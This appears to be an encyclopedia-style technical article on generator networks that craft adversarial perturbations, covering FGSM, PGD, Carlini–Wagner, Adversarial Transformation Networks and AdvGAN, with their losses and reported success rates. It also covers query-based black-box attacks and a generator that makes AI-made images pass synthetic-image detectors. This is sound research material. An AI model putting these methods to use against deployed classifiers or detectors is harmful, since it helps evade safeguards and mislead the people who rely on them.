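# Generator networks for adversarial perturbations: AdvGAN, ATN and the limits of black-box attack

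## Adversarial examples, attacker access, and what a generator replaces

A generator network for adversarial perturbations is a neural network that takes an input, usually an image, and outputs a small change that makes another neural network misclassify it. An attacker trains the generator once, on many images, and can then produce a perturbation for any new image with a single run of the network, called a forward pass. Researchers proposed the idea in 2017 as a faster alternative to attacks that compute each perturbation separately. They intended it both for fooling classifiers and for supplying training data that might make classifiers harder to fool.

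### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier $f$ assigns an input $x$ to one of a fixed number of classes. For an image, $x$ is a long list of pixel values, often scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

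The probabilities sum to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true class. This loss is near zero when $p_y(x)$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y(x)$ approaches 0.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person sees little or no difference. The change, $\delta$, is called the perturbation, and adding it to the original input $x$ gives the altered input $x' = x + \delta$. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found an adversarial example for every image they tried in every network they studied. Random noise was much less effective. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half still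 got the right label, whereas a perturbation many times weaker, computed to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter using only a weighted sum. Suppose the sum has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$. If each input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\epsilon m n$. No input changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of inputs, which is large for an image.

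"Small" needs a measure, and two are standard:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. They can differ widely. Turning a single pixel of a 28×28 grey digit from black to white has size 1 under both, but changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 0.1 under L∞ and 2.8 under L2. Most attacks work within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed, usually per pixel. Typical budgets are 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST (handwritten digits), 8 out of 255 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures in ten classes) and 10 or 16 out of 255 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Changes of 0.3 on MNIST are clearly visible, but the digit stays legible. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini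 and Wagner (2016) accept that no such norm matches human perception perfectly, and use these norms because other researchers do.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, the target class $t$. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can therefore succeed with any of 999 labels, and a targeted attack with only one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that get a wrong label or, for a targeted attack, the target class. Some papers instead report the fooling rate, which is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not it was right before. The choice of measure matters when the classifier is weak. One of the ImageNet classifiers attacked in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) was right on only 71% of clean images. Without any perturbation,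 the error rate over all images is already 29%, while the fooling rate is zero.

### Attacks that start afresh for every image

The classic attacks keep a classifier's weights fixed and change the image to raise the loss, unlike training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss. They need the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, also used to train the network, computes this gradient in one backward pass.

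The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so almost every pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$. It raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9% with $\epsilon = 0.25$, and that of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 87% with $\epsilon = 0.1$. In a well-known example, a step of 0.007 makes an ImageNet classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

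One step treats the loss as if it were a straight slope, which it isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^k), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. FGSM is the one-step case. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

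Carlini and Wagner asked a different question: how small can a targeted perturbation get? Their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\ 0\right)$$

The second term falls to zero once the target class has the highest logit, after which only the size of the perturbation matters. The constant $c$ balances the two terms and has to be found separately for each image. In their experiments, this took 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or up to 200,000 steps per image. Much of this was a precaution, since the optimiser usually came close to its final answer within the first 1,000 steps. Their attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

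FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack require vastly different amounts of computation, but each needs the target model's gradient at the image under attack. Computing that gradient requires the model's architecture and weights, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) stress in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. An attacker who loses access to the weights can therefore no longer run any of the three on a new image.

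### What the attacker can see

A lot therefore depends on the attacker's access to the target model. The levels below are listed from most access to least. A query is one input sent to the model to read its output.

| Level of access | What the attacker gets from the target model |
|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and gradients, throughout the attack |
| Semi-white-box | Weights and gradients while a generator trains, nothing afterwards |
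| Black-box with scores | Class probabilities or logits for each query |
| Black-box with labels only | The predicted label for each query |
| No queries | Nothing |

The term "semi-white-box" comes from *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the generator AdvGAN. Despite the "semi", the attacker needs everything a white-box attacker needs while training the generator, and needs less only after training.

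With scores but no gradients, an attacker can estimate the gradient by trial. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add a random pattern $u_i$ to the image, subtract the same pattern, and compare the probability of the target class in the two cases:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_t(x+\sigma u_i) - p_t(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

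Each pattern gets a positive weight if it helps the attack and a negative weight if it hurts, and the weighted sum points roughly along the true gradient. PGD then uses this estimate as its gradient. Each estimate takes $2n$ queries, and these add up over the attack. On an ImageNet classifier with $\epsilon = 0.05$, targeted attacks succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries each.

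An attack is far harder when the attacker sees only labels, because a small change to the image usually leaves the label unchanged and the attacker learns nothing. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute for the missing score by randomly perturbing each image many times and measuring how robust the target label was to the changes. Their attack succeeded 90% of the time, with a median of 2.7 million queries. One commercial image classifier charged about $2.40 per thousand predictions at the time, so the median attack would have cost roughly $6,500 per image.

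Other label-only methods need fewer queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that they usually need up to tens of thousands, all very similar to one another, and a defender can look for that similarity. The label-only setting is worth the effort because real applications typically return only the label, as *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) points out. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge made the same argument in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

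An attacker can also attack a different model in place of the target. This can be a surrogate model, which is an existing classifier that the attacker has full access to, or a distilled copy, which the attacker trains to imitate the target model's answers to queries. (The literature often uses "substitute" for either.) The attacker can compute gradients on either one. The resulting adversarial examples transfer if they also fool the target model. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in 2013 between networks with different architectures, and even between networks with no training images in common.

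Adversarial examples transfer between models, but unevenly. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, using an iterated form of FGSM with a budget of 16/255. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time.

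### One network in place of many optimisations

A per-image attack solves a fresh problem for every $x$: find the $\delta$ within budget that minimises $L(f(x+\delta), t)$. A generator $G$ with weights $\theta$ replaces all of those problems with one:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x} L\left(f(x + G_\theta(x)),\ t\right) \quad \text{with each } G_\theta(x) \text{ kept small}$$

During training, $G$ takes an image and outputs a perturbation, which is added to the image to give $x'$. The target model, whose weights stay frozen, then processes $x'$, and the loss is backpropagated through it into $G$. By the chain rule, the gradient used to update $\theta$ is the product of $\partial L/\partial x'$ and $\partial G/\partial\theta$. The first is the gradient that FGSM uses, evaluated at the perturbed image. Training the generator therefore uses the same information as a per-image attack, but stores the result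 in weights that the attacker keeps.

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) train a network to produce adversarial examples in a single forward pass, instead of searching for each one by gradient descent. They compare this with a similar change in artistic style transfer, the repainting of a photograph in the manner of a given painter. In 2015, Gatys and colleagues froze an image network and used gradient descent to adjust the picture's pixels until the network's internal activations matched the style. A year later, Ulyanov and colleagues trained a separate network to approximate the result in a single forward pass.

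Replacing PGD with a trained generator removes the gradient feedback used to correct the perturbation. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step and adjusts the perturbation accordingly, whereas the generator produces its perturbation in one forward pass and must infer from the image alone what the gradient would have shown. If the target model has changed since the generator was trained, the forward pass will not reveal it.

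Some of these generators borrow from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two networks against each other. Its generator turns a random vector $z$ into, say, a picture of a face. Its discriminator $D$ looks at real and generated pictures and outputs the probability that a given one is real. Training alternates between them, with $D$ raising and $G$ lowering the quantity

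$$\mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_z \log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)$$

until, ideally, the discriminator can no longer tell the two kinds apart. This rewards realism and nothing else. The pressure to fool a classifier has to come from the target model's own loss, so a generator for attacks can do without a discriminator, and several do. "Adversarial training" is a separate matter again. As Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, note, in this field the phrase usually means a defence, namely training a classifier on adversarial examples.

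The first generators for images appeared within a year of each other. Baluja and Fischer posted the Adversarial Transformation Network (ATN) in March 2017. Its loss balanced keeping the output close to the original image against making the target model give the wrong label. In August, Hayes and Danezis followed with a generator that takes random noise instead of an image and produces a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that fools a model on most inputs. Brendel and colleagues listed this attack among those that use only the model's scores, but training in the January 2018 revision of Hayes and Danezis's paper requires white-box access, because it passes the target model's error back into the generator.

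*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, December 2017) covered universal and image-dependent perturbations in one framework. Its method scaled the generator's output to a fixed budget, which ATN had lacked. Adding a discriminator to the universal generator made the results worse. AdvGAN, published in January 2018, used a discriminator to make the perturbed images look natural. Xiao and colleagues describe AdvGAN as independent of ATN and mention that Hu and Tan had already used a GAN to disguise malware.

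The basic method has changed little since. *GENADA* (2026) trains a generator against a frozen time-series classifier. During training, it passes the generator's output through tanh, which is smooth, so that gradients can flow. At attack time, it replaces tanh with the sign function, which FGSM also uses.

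## Adversarial Transformation Networks: training a network to fool one classifier

The ATN was the earliest of these image generators and has one of the simplest training loops. In 2017 Baluja and Fischer tested it on small MNIST classifiers and on Inception ResNet v2, then one of the best ImageNet models. Better classifiers have since replaced both, so the success rates are now useful mainly for comparing one ATN with another. But an attack on detectors of AI-made images, published in October 2026, still uses almost the same training scheme.

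### One training step

In an ATN, the output of $G$ is the whole altered image $x'$, not just the perturbation. The definition allows untargeted versions, but Baluja and Fischer concentrated on targeted ones trained with white-box access. Each works for one target model $f$ and one target class $t$. With $f$ frozen, a training step runs as follows:

1. The clean image $x$ enters $f$, which outputs class probabilities $y = f(x)$.
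2. The attacker edits $y$ into a goal $r(y,t)$, a similar set of probabilities in which $t$ has the highest value.
3. The same image enters $G$, which outputs $x'$.
4. The altered image $x'$ enters $f$, which outputs new probabilities $y'$.
5. The loss combines the distance from $x'$ to $x$ with the distance from $y'$ to the goal.
6. Backpropagation carries the error back through $f$ to the pixels of $x'$, and from there into the weights of $G$, which change slightly.

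Over a whole set of training images, this amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \left[\beta\, L_X\big(G_\theta(x),\, x\big) + L_Y\big(f(G_\theta(x)),\ r(f(x),t)\big)\right]$$

where $L_X$ measures the change to the image, $L_Y$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the goal, and the number $\beta$ sets the weight of one against the other.

This training loop doesn't use the true label of $x$, because it builds the target from the classifier's own output. The attacker needs images of roughly the right kind, but they can be unlabeled.

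Because the loss has two terms, so does the gradient that reaches the weights of $G$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \left(\beta\,\frac{\partial L_X}{\partial x'} + \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial y'}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x'}\right)\frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta}$$

The bracket has one entry per pixel. Its $L_X$ part pulls each pixel back towards its original value, and its $L_Y$ part pushes the pixel in the direction that brings the classifier's output closer to the goal. Because $G$ uses the same weights for every image, it can only learn changes that work on many images or that depend on features visible in the input image.

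If $G$ is not much larger than $f$, a trained ATN is faster than even FGSM, which needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier.

### Closeness against deception

Ideally, $L_X$ would match human perception. Baluja and Fischer instead used the L2 distance between the two images, which they found sufficient. As Wiyatno and colleagues point out, the scheme does not depend on that choice, and others have compared images using a network's internal features.

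The objective needs both terms. With $L_X$ alone, the best $G$ would copy its input, and with $L_Y$ alone, $G$ could ignore the input and produce the same image of the target class every time. Copying is the more troublesome failure because it already brings $L_X$ to zero. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019), which applies the ATN objective to time-series classifiers, therefore stresses that $L_Y$ must be carefully designed to penalize copying heavily.

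Changing an image's label lowers an ATN's total loss only if $L_Y$ falls by more than $\beta$ times the rise in $L_X$. If an image needs a large change and $\beta$ is high enough, the loss is lower when the label stays the same, so even a perfectly trained ATN would fail on that image. An ATN uses one $\beta$ for all images. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by searching for a separate balancing constant for each image.

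The penalty also sets no limit on how much a single pixel can change. It discourages large changes overall, but a few pixels can still change a great deal if that lowers $L_Y$ enough. *GENADA* instead uses a tanh function to keep every value of the perturbation within $\epsilon$, so its basic training loss needs no closeness term and consists only of the classification loss for the wrong label.

### The reranking function

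The obvious goal for $L_Y$ is a probability of 1 for the target class and 0 for everything else, known as a one-hot goal. Baluja and Fischer used a gentler one. Their reranking function takes the classifier's output for the clean image, raises the target class above the current winner, and leaves the other classes in their old order:

$$r_\alpha(y,t)_k \ \propto\ \begin{cases}\alpha \cdot \max_j y_j & \text{if } k = t\\ y_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

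The symbol $\propto$ means that a final division makes the values sum to 1. The constant $\alpha$, which must be greater than 1, sets how far the target class's value should exceed the others.

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a clean image, and the third class is the target. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the third value becomes $1.5 \times 0.7 = 1.05$. Dividing the three values by their new sum, 1.95, gives a goal of about (0.36, 0.10, 0.54). The third class now has the highest value, and the other two keep their order and their ratio of 3.5 to 1.

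This goal is much closer to the classifier's original output than the one-hot goal (0, 0, 1), with a Euclidean distance of 0.56 instead of 1.16. Preserving the order matters because the lower-ranked classes also reflect what is in the picture. A handwritten 3 may look a little like an 8, and a classifier will often rank 8 second. To push the 8 down too, $G$ would have to alter the digit in ways that don't help the attack. In Baluja and Fischer's illustration, a classifier ranks the digits 3, 8, 5, 0, 4, 1, 9, 7, 6, 2 for an image of a 3. An ATN whose target class is 7 should change the ranking to 7, 3, 8, 5, 0, 4, 1, 9, 6, 2, moving the 7 to the front and keeping the other digits in the same order.

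The gentler goal produces less confident mistakes. It sets the target class's probability to exactly $\alpha$ times that of the original class, so with $\alpha = 1.5$ the target probability can never exceed $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. If the classifier was almost certain about the clean image, the goal is roughly 0.6 for the target class and 0.4 for the original one. An ATN that meets this goal perfectly changes the label but leaves the original class a fairly close second. An attacker who wanted a confident mistake would need a larger $\alpha$ or the one-hot goal.

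### Adding a perturbation or redrawing the picture

Baluja and Fischer built $G$ in two forms. A perturbation ATN (P-ATN) computes a change and adds it to the image:

$$x' = \tanh\big(x + \mathcal{G}(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the trainable core of the network, and tanh keeps every pixel in the valid range, which is −1 to 1 for these images. With small initial weights, $\mathcal{G}(x)$ starts near zero, so the output starts close to the original image and the network can learn small changes from there. The initial output is not an exact copy because tanh slightly flattens the contrast, turning a pixel value of 0.9 into 0.72, for example.

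The other form is adversarial autoencoding (AAE). An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input through a series of layers, often with a narrow layer in the middle. An AAE network learns to do the same while also minimizing $L_Y$, so it regenerates the whole image with the adversarial signal included.

P-ATNs preserve most of a photograph's pixels and concentrate their changes in a small region, usually along an edge or in a corner. AAE networks spread their changes widely and lose fine detail everywhere, because the layers that shrink the image discard the exact positions of edges. $L_X$ penalizes a sharp edge in the wrong place more than a blurred one, so the networks learn to blur. Baluja and Fischer suggest that where the network can't reproduce detail, it can fill in a pattern that helps fool the classifier. In one picture of a dog, several AAE networks left the sky nearly untouched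 and made substantial changes around the edges of the dog's face.

### Ten networks for ten digits

The MNIST experiments used AAE networks to attack a small convolutional classifier with 98.6% accuracy. Baluja and Fischer trained one ATN for each combination of target digit, three architectures of $G$ and three values of $\beta$, for a total of 90 networks. The test excluded images that the classifier already assigned to the target class. Each figure below is the average success rate of ten networks.

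| Architecture of $G$ | $\beta = 0.010$ | $\beta = 0.005$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers only | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional layers, then fully connected | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional layers, then upsampling layers | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Success rises steeply as $\beta$ falls, and $\beta$ matters more than the architecture. But as $\beta$ falls, the digits in the sample images also look less like the originals. At the highest $\beta$, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that the ATN could make the classifier read as a 1, but at the two lower values they did. This is expected, because the objective penalizes large changes to an image more heavily when $\beta$ is high.

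Reranking mostly worked as intended. When an attack succeeded, the original digit came second in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the architecture and $\beta$. The order of the other classes was less exact, with each moving about one place on average. The ATNs left the empty background empty and mostly darkened faint parts of existing strokes. In some digits, especially those turned into a 1, they strengthened the vertical strokes. Many earlier attacks, by contrast, tended to scatter speckles over the picture.

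Besides gradients, white-box access exposes the classifier's activations, and Baluja and Fischer tried giving $G$ those of the last hidden layer for the clean image as an extra input. Success rates changed little. The fully connected architecture went from 95.9% to 95.4% at the lowest $\beta$, and gains elsewhere were at most about six points. The original class ranked second more reliably. This kind of ATN also loses much of the benefit of a generator, because the attacker must run the classifier on every new image to get the activations.

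Baluja and Fischer passed 1,000 test digits through all ten ATNs of the third architecture, at $\beta = 0.005$, and all ten succeeded on 283 of them. If each network failed on a random set of digits, success rates around 82% would give fewer than 200, so some digits are evidently easier to attack than others, whatever the target class.

"Adversarial Transformation Networks" also tested the networks in a chain, feeding the output of the ATN for 0 into the ATN for 1, and so on up to 9. All ten now succeeded on 741 digits. Each network erases a little more of the original digit and adds only a few new pixels, so later networks have less to overcome. By the end of the chain, most images were no longer recognisable, so they were no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense. Success rates can therefore be misleading when there is no limit on the size of the change.

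Baluja and Fischer also tried these ATNs on four other MNIST classifiers, mostly with poor results.

### Twenty networks against Inception ResNet v2

ImageNet is a much harder test. Inception ResNet v2 takes colour images of 299×299 pixels, or 268,203 values each, and classified about 80% of the validation images correctly. Targeting every class would have required 1,000 ATNs, so Baluja and Fischer chose four classes: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra.

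They trained five networks for each class, three AAEs and two P-ATNs. Base-Deconv appeared in both forms. It reuses the first layers of Inception ResNet v2 itself, then restores the result to full size with deconvolutions, layers that turn a small grid of values into a larger one. Resize-Conv enlarges by interpolation instead, which avoids the checkerboard patterns that deconvolutions often leave but makes the pictures very smooth. Conv-Deconv is a larger stack of convolutions and deconvolutions. Conv-FC, used only as a P-ATN, ends in a fully connected layer with separate weights for every pixel and colour channel, so it has 234 million parameters, compared with 3 to 13 million for the others.

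All 20 networks used $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$. Each trained for 6,400 steps of 20 images, a total of 128,000 images, or about a tenth of the training set. The table gives the share of 1,000 validation images that Inception ResNet v2 assigned to the target class after the attack.

| Form | Architecture | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-ATN | Base-Deconv | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
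| P-ATN | Conv-FC | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| AAE | Base-Deconv | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| AAE | Resize-Conv | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| AAE | Conv-Deconv | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

Baluja and Fischer conclude that the AAE form is better, both in success rate and in how reliably it trains. The Base-Deconv results support this most directly, because that architecture did better as an AAE network for every class. Blur alone cannot explain the result, because there is no reason blurring photographs would make the classifier label 88% of them as zebras.

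The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Leaving out volcano, the Conv-FC P-ATN averages 81%, ahead of two of the three AAE networks, which average about 70%. The P-ATNs also preserved more of the original picture, and the two forms had no common perturbation budget. Each cell comes from only one trained network, so it's hard to say how much the numbers would change with retraining.

The two volcano failures are puzzling. All three AAE networks reached 87% or more on that class, so the class itself was not the obstacle. Baluja and Fischer had also tuned $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the learning rate using volcano as the only target class. They do not explain the failures.

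The successful P-ATNs mostly ignored the input and added nearly the same perturbation, in the same place, to every image. A network that does this either finds a pattern that works on a large share of images or fails on almost all of them, which may explain the results of 0.2% and 0.0%. A P-ATN also starts close to copying its input, where $L_X$ is already low, and 6,400 steps at a single shared setting may have been too few to move beyond copying. This explanation is a guess that could be tested with longer runs or a smaller $\beta$.

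A P-ATN that adds the same pattern to every image has in effect learned a universal perturbation, and a stored image could replace its forward pass with little loss. With soccer ball as the target class, Conv-FC added a faint piece of a soccer ball to the lower left corner of every picture. Baluja and Fischer compare this to DeepDream, a Google technique from 2015 that exaggerates whatever patterns a network detects in an image. They attribute the faint soccer ball to the final fully connected layer, which can give each pixel a fixed output.

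The changes made by the AAE networks depended far more on the individual image. One network got a space shuttle classified as a zebra by darkening the lines on the tarmac and giving them a more organic shape. The classifier labeled a dog as a volcano after a network added a few orange dots to the dog's face. Baluja and Fischer thought this variety might help ATNs evade detectors built for earlier attacks, and might make ATNs useful for adversarial training, but they tested neither idea.

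### The scheme after 2017

*Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) says that ATNs are fast and take little computation to use, but are less effective than strong per-image attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. That is a fair reading of the ImageNet table, where even the best result fails to fool the classifier on 8% of images.

The lack of a limit on perturbation size was easier to fix. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, changed the loss functions to produce untargeted adversarial examples within an L∞ limit. Their improved ATN placed second in the untargeted task of that year's Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses.

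The most similar recent attack targets classifiers with only two classes, "real" and "fake". *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder called Tricker to redraw AI-made images so that a frozen detector classifies them as real photographs. As in an ATN, the loss adds an error in the detector's output to $\beta$ times an error in the image. Tricker's target output is one-hot instead of reranked. With two classes, there is no order among the non-target classes to preserve, and reranking with $\alpha = 1.5$ would always set the target to 0.6 for "real" and 0.4 for "fake".

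After a white-box attack, detectors flagged an average of only 0.71% of the fake images across 20 combinations of four detectors and five image-making models. The trade-off from MNIST also reappeared. In a test with one detector and one image-making model, the success rate reached nearly 99% by the third pass through the training data with a small $\beta$, but stayed at around 82% with a large one.

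Picture quality suffered much less than in 2017. Tricker is a U-Net, an autoencoder with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the early layers directly to the late ones, so it can avoid the loss of edges that blurred the AAE images. Awad and colleagues compared three U-Nets of about the same size at a low $\beta$. All three fooled the detector almost every time, but a plain convolutional version reproduced the pictures noticeably worse than versions with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. They conclude that a high success rate depends mainly on the choice of $\beta$.

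## AdvGAN: adding a discriminator and a limit on the perturbation

The ATN uses a single penalty, the distance between the original and altered images, both to keep the change small and to keep the picture natural. AdvGAN uses separate terms for these two goals. It penalises a perturbation only above a chosen size, and it trains a discriminator to spot perturbed images so that the generator learns to make them look real. Most later generators also limit the size of the perturbation, often more strictly, but many are trained without a discriminator.

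### Three networks and three losses

The generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, which is added to $x$ to give the altered image $x' = x + G(x)$. The discriminator $D$ is trained to distinguish clean images from altered ones. The target model $f$ classifies $x'$, and its weights stay frozen. Xiao and colleagues took the designs of $G$ and $D$ from work on image-to-image translation, such as turning a sketch into a photograph.

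The fooling loss pushes $f$ towards the target class $t$. Any classification loss would do, but the experiments use the one from the Carlini–Wagner attack:

$$L_{\text{fool}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\right)$$

If the target class has a logit of 4 and the strongest other class has 9, the loss is 5. Once the loss reaches zero, making the classifier more confident in its mistake doesn't reduce it further.

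The GAN loss is the standard one, with the altered image in place of a picture made from random numbers:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\left(1 - D(x')\right)$$

The real examples come from the image's original class, so the discriminator would reject a 3 redrawn as a convincing 7. In practice, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which tend to make GAN training more stable. $D$ then learns to output 1 for clean images and 0 for altered ones, while $G$ is trained to bring the output for altered images up to 1.

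The hinge loss discourages large perturbations:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\left(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\right)$$

It is zero as long as the perturbation's L2 norm stays below the threshold $c$, and above that it grows in proportion to the excess. The full objective combines the three, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as weights:

$$\min_G \max_D\ \left[L_{\text{fool}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}\right]$$

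Only the GAN loss depends on $D$, so training alternates between two updates:

1. $G$ perturbs a batch of 128 images. With $G$ fixed, $D$ takes a step towards telling the clean images from the altered ones.
2. With $D$ fixed, the altered images pass through both $D$ and $f$. Backpropagation carries all three losses back to $G$, which takes a step to lower their weighted sum.

An output of all zeros would satisfy both the GAN loss and the hinge loss, since an unchanged image is realistic. Only the fooling loss pushes $G$ to change the image. If $\alpha$ is too high, the generator may therefore learn to produce almost no perturbation, much as an ATN with a high $\beta$ can end up copying its input. The hinge loss is less likely to cause this because it doesn't penalize perturbations smaller than $c$.

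### Ways of bounding the output

Like the ATN's penalty, the hinge loss does not guarantee that the perturbation stays within a budget, because the generator can exceed $c$ if this lowers the fooling loss enough. It also penalizes the L2 norm, whereas Xiao and colleagues report their results under L∞ limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

No choice of $c$ makes the L2 limit equivalent to the L∞ limit. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 8.4. A threshold of $c = 8.4$ would therefore allow every perturbation within the L∞ limit, but also one that turns 70 pixels from black to white. Using the L2 norm alone, $c$ would have to be 0.3 to rule out every pixel change above 0.3, and this would exclude nearly all the perturbations the L∞ limit allows. Enforcing the L∞ limit therefore requires another step, such as clipping. If the generator was trained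 without that step, clipping may remove part of the change that fooled the classifier.

Carlini and Wagner found that penalising the L∞ norm directly works very badly with gradient descent. The norm depends only on the largest change, so the penalty has no effect on any other pixel. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. A gradient step reduces the first change and may let the second grow past it. The next step does the reverse, and the two pixels can keep alternating like this with almost no progress.

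Other generators build the limit into the output. In the table, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and "average size" means the mean absolute change per pixel.

| Method | Perturbation | Every pixel within $\epsilon$? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft hinge | $G(x)$, penalised when its L2 norm exceeds $c$ | No |
| Scaled tanh | $\epsilon \tanh(G(x))$ | Yes |
| Rescaling by the largest change | $G(x) \cdot \min\left(1,\ \epsilon / \lVert G(x) \rVert_\infty\right)$ | Yes |
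| Rescaling by the average change | $\epsilon \cdot G(x)\ /$ average size of $G(x)$ | No |
| Hard clipping | $G(x)$ with each entry cut off at $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ | Yes |

Scaled tanh limits the perturbation because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. An early example is *NAG* (2017), whose generator turns ten random numbers into a perturbation and ends in a layer that computes $10\tanh$. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) uses the same form and needs no separate penalty on size. But tanh flattens out near its limits. At a raw output of 3, it has reached 0.995 and its slope is about a hundredth of the slope at zero, so training is slow to correct a pixel that has moved close to the limit in the wrong direction.

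Tanh also leaves part of the budget unused, since most pixels change by less than $\epsilon$. At attack time, *GENADA* therefore switches to the sign function, which moves every value by exactly $\epsilon$. A value that tanh would have moved by a hundredth of the budget now moves by all of it. The generator never trained on such perturbations.

Poursaeed and colleagues rescale the whole perturbation to fit the limit. This preserves its pattern, but under the L∞ norm one extreme pixel shrinks the changes to all the others. If one pixel has a raw change of 1 and the rest have 0.1, a limit of 0.1 reduces the rest to 0.01. Rescaling also works with the L2 norm, and the choice of norm affects what the generator learns. One of their universal perturbations, made under an L2 limit, put a bird-like shape in the top left corner, while another, made under an L∞ limit, spread over the whole picture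 and changed each pixel by the full amount allowed.

*OMG-ATTACK* (2023) rescales the perturbation to a fixed average size, which is a much looser limit than an L∞ limit on the change to each pixel. With an average of 0.05, a tenth of the pixels can change by 0.5 if the rest stay the same. This suits a generator that concentrates its changes in a few places, but the results are not comparable with those under an L∞ limit of 0.05.

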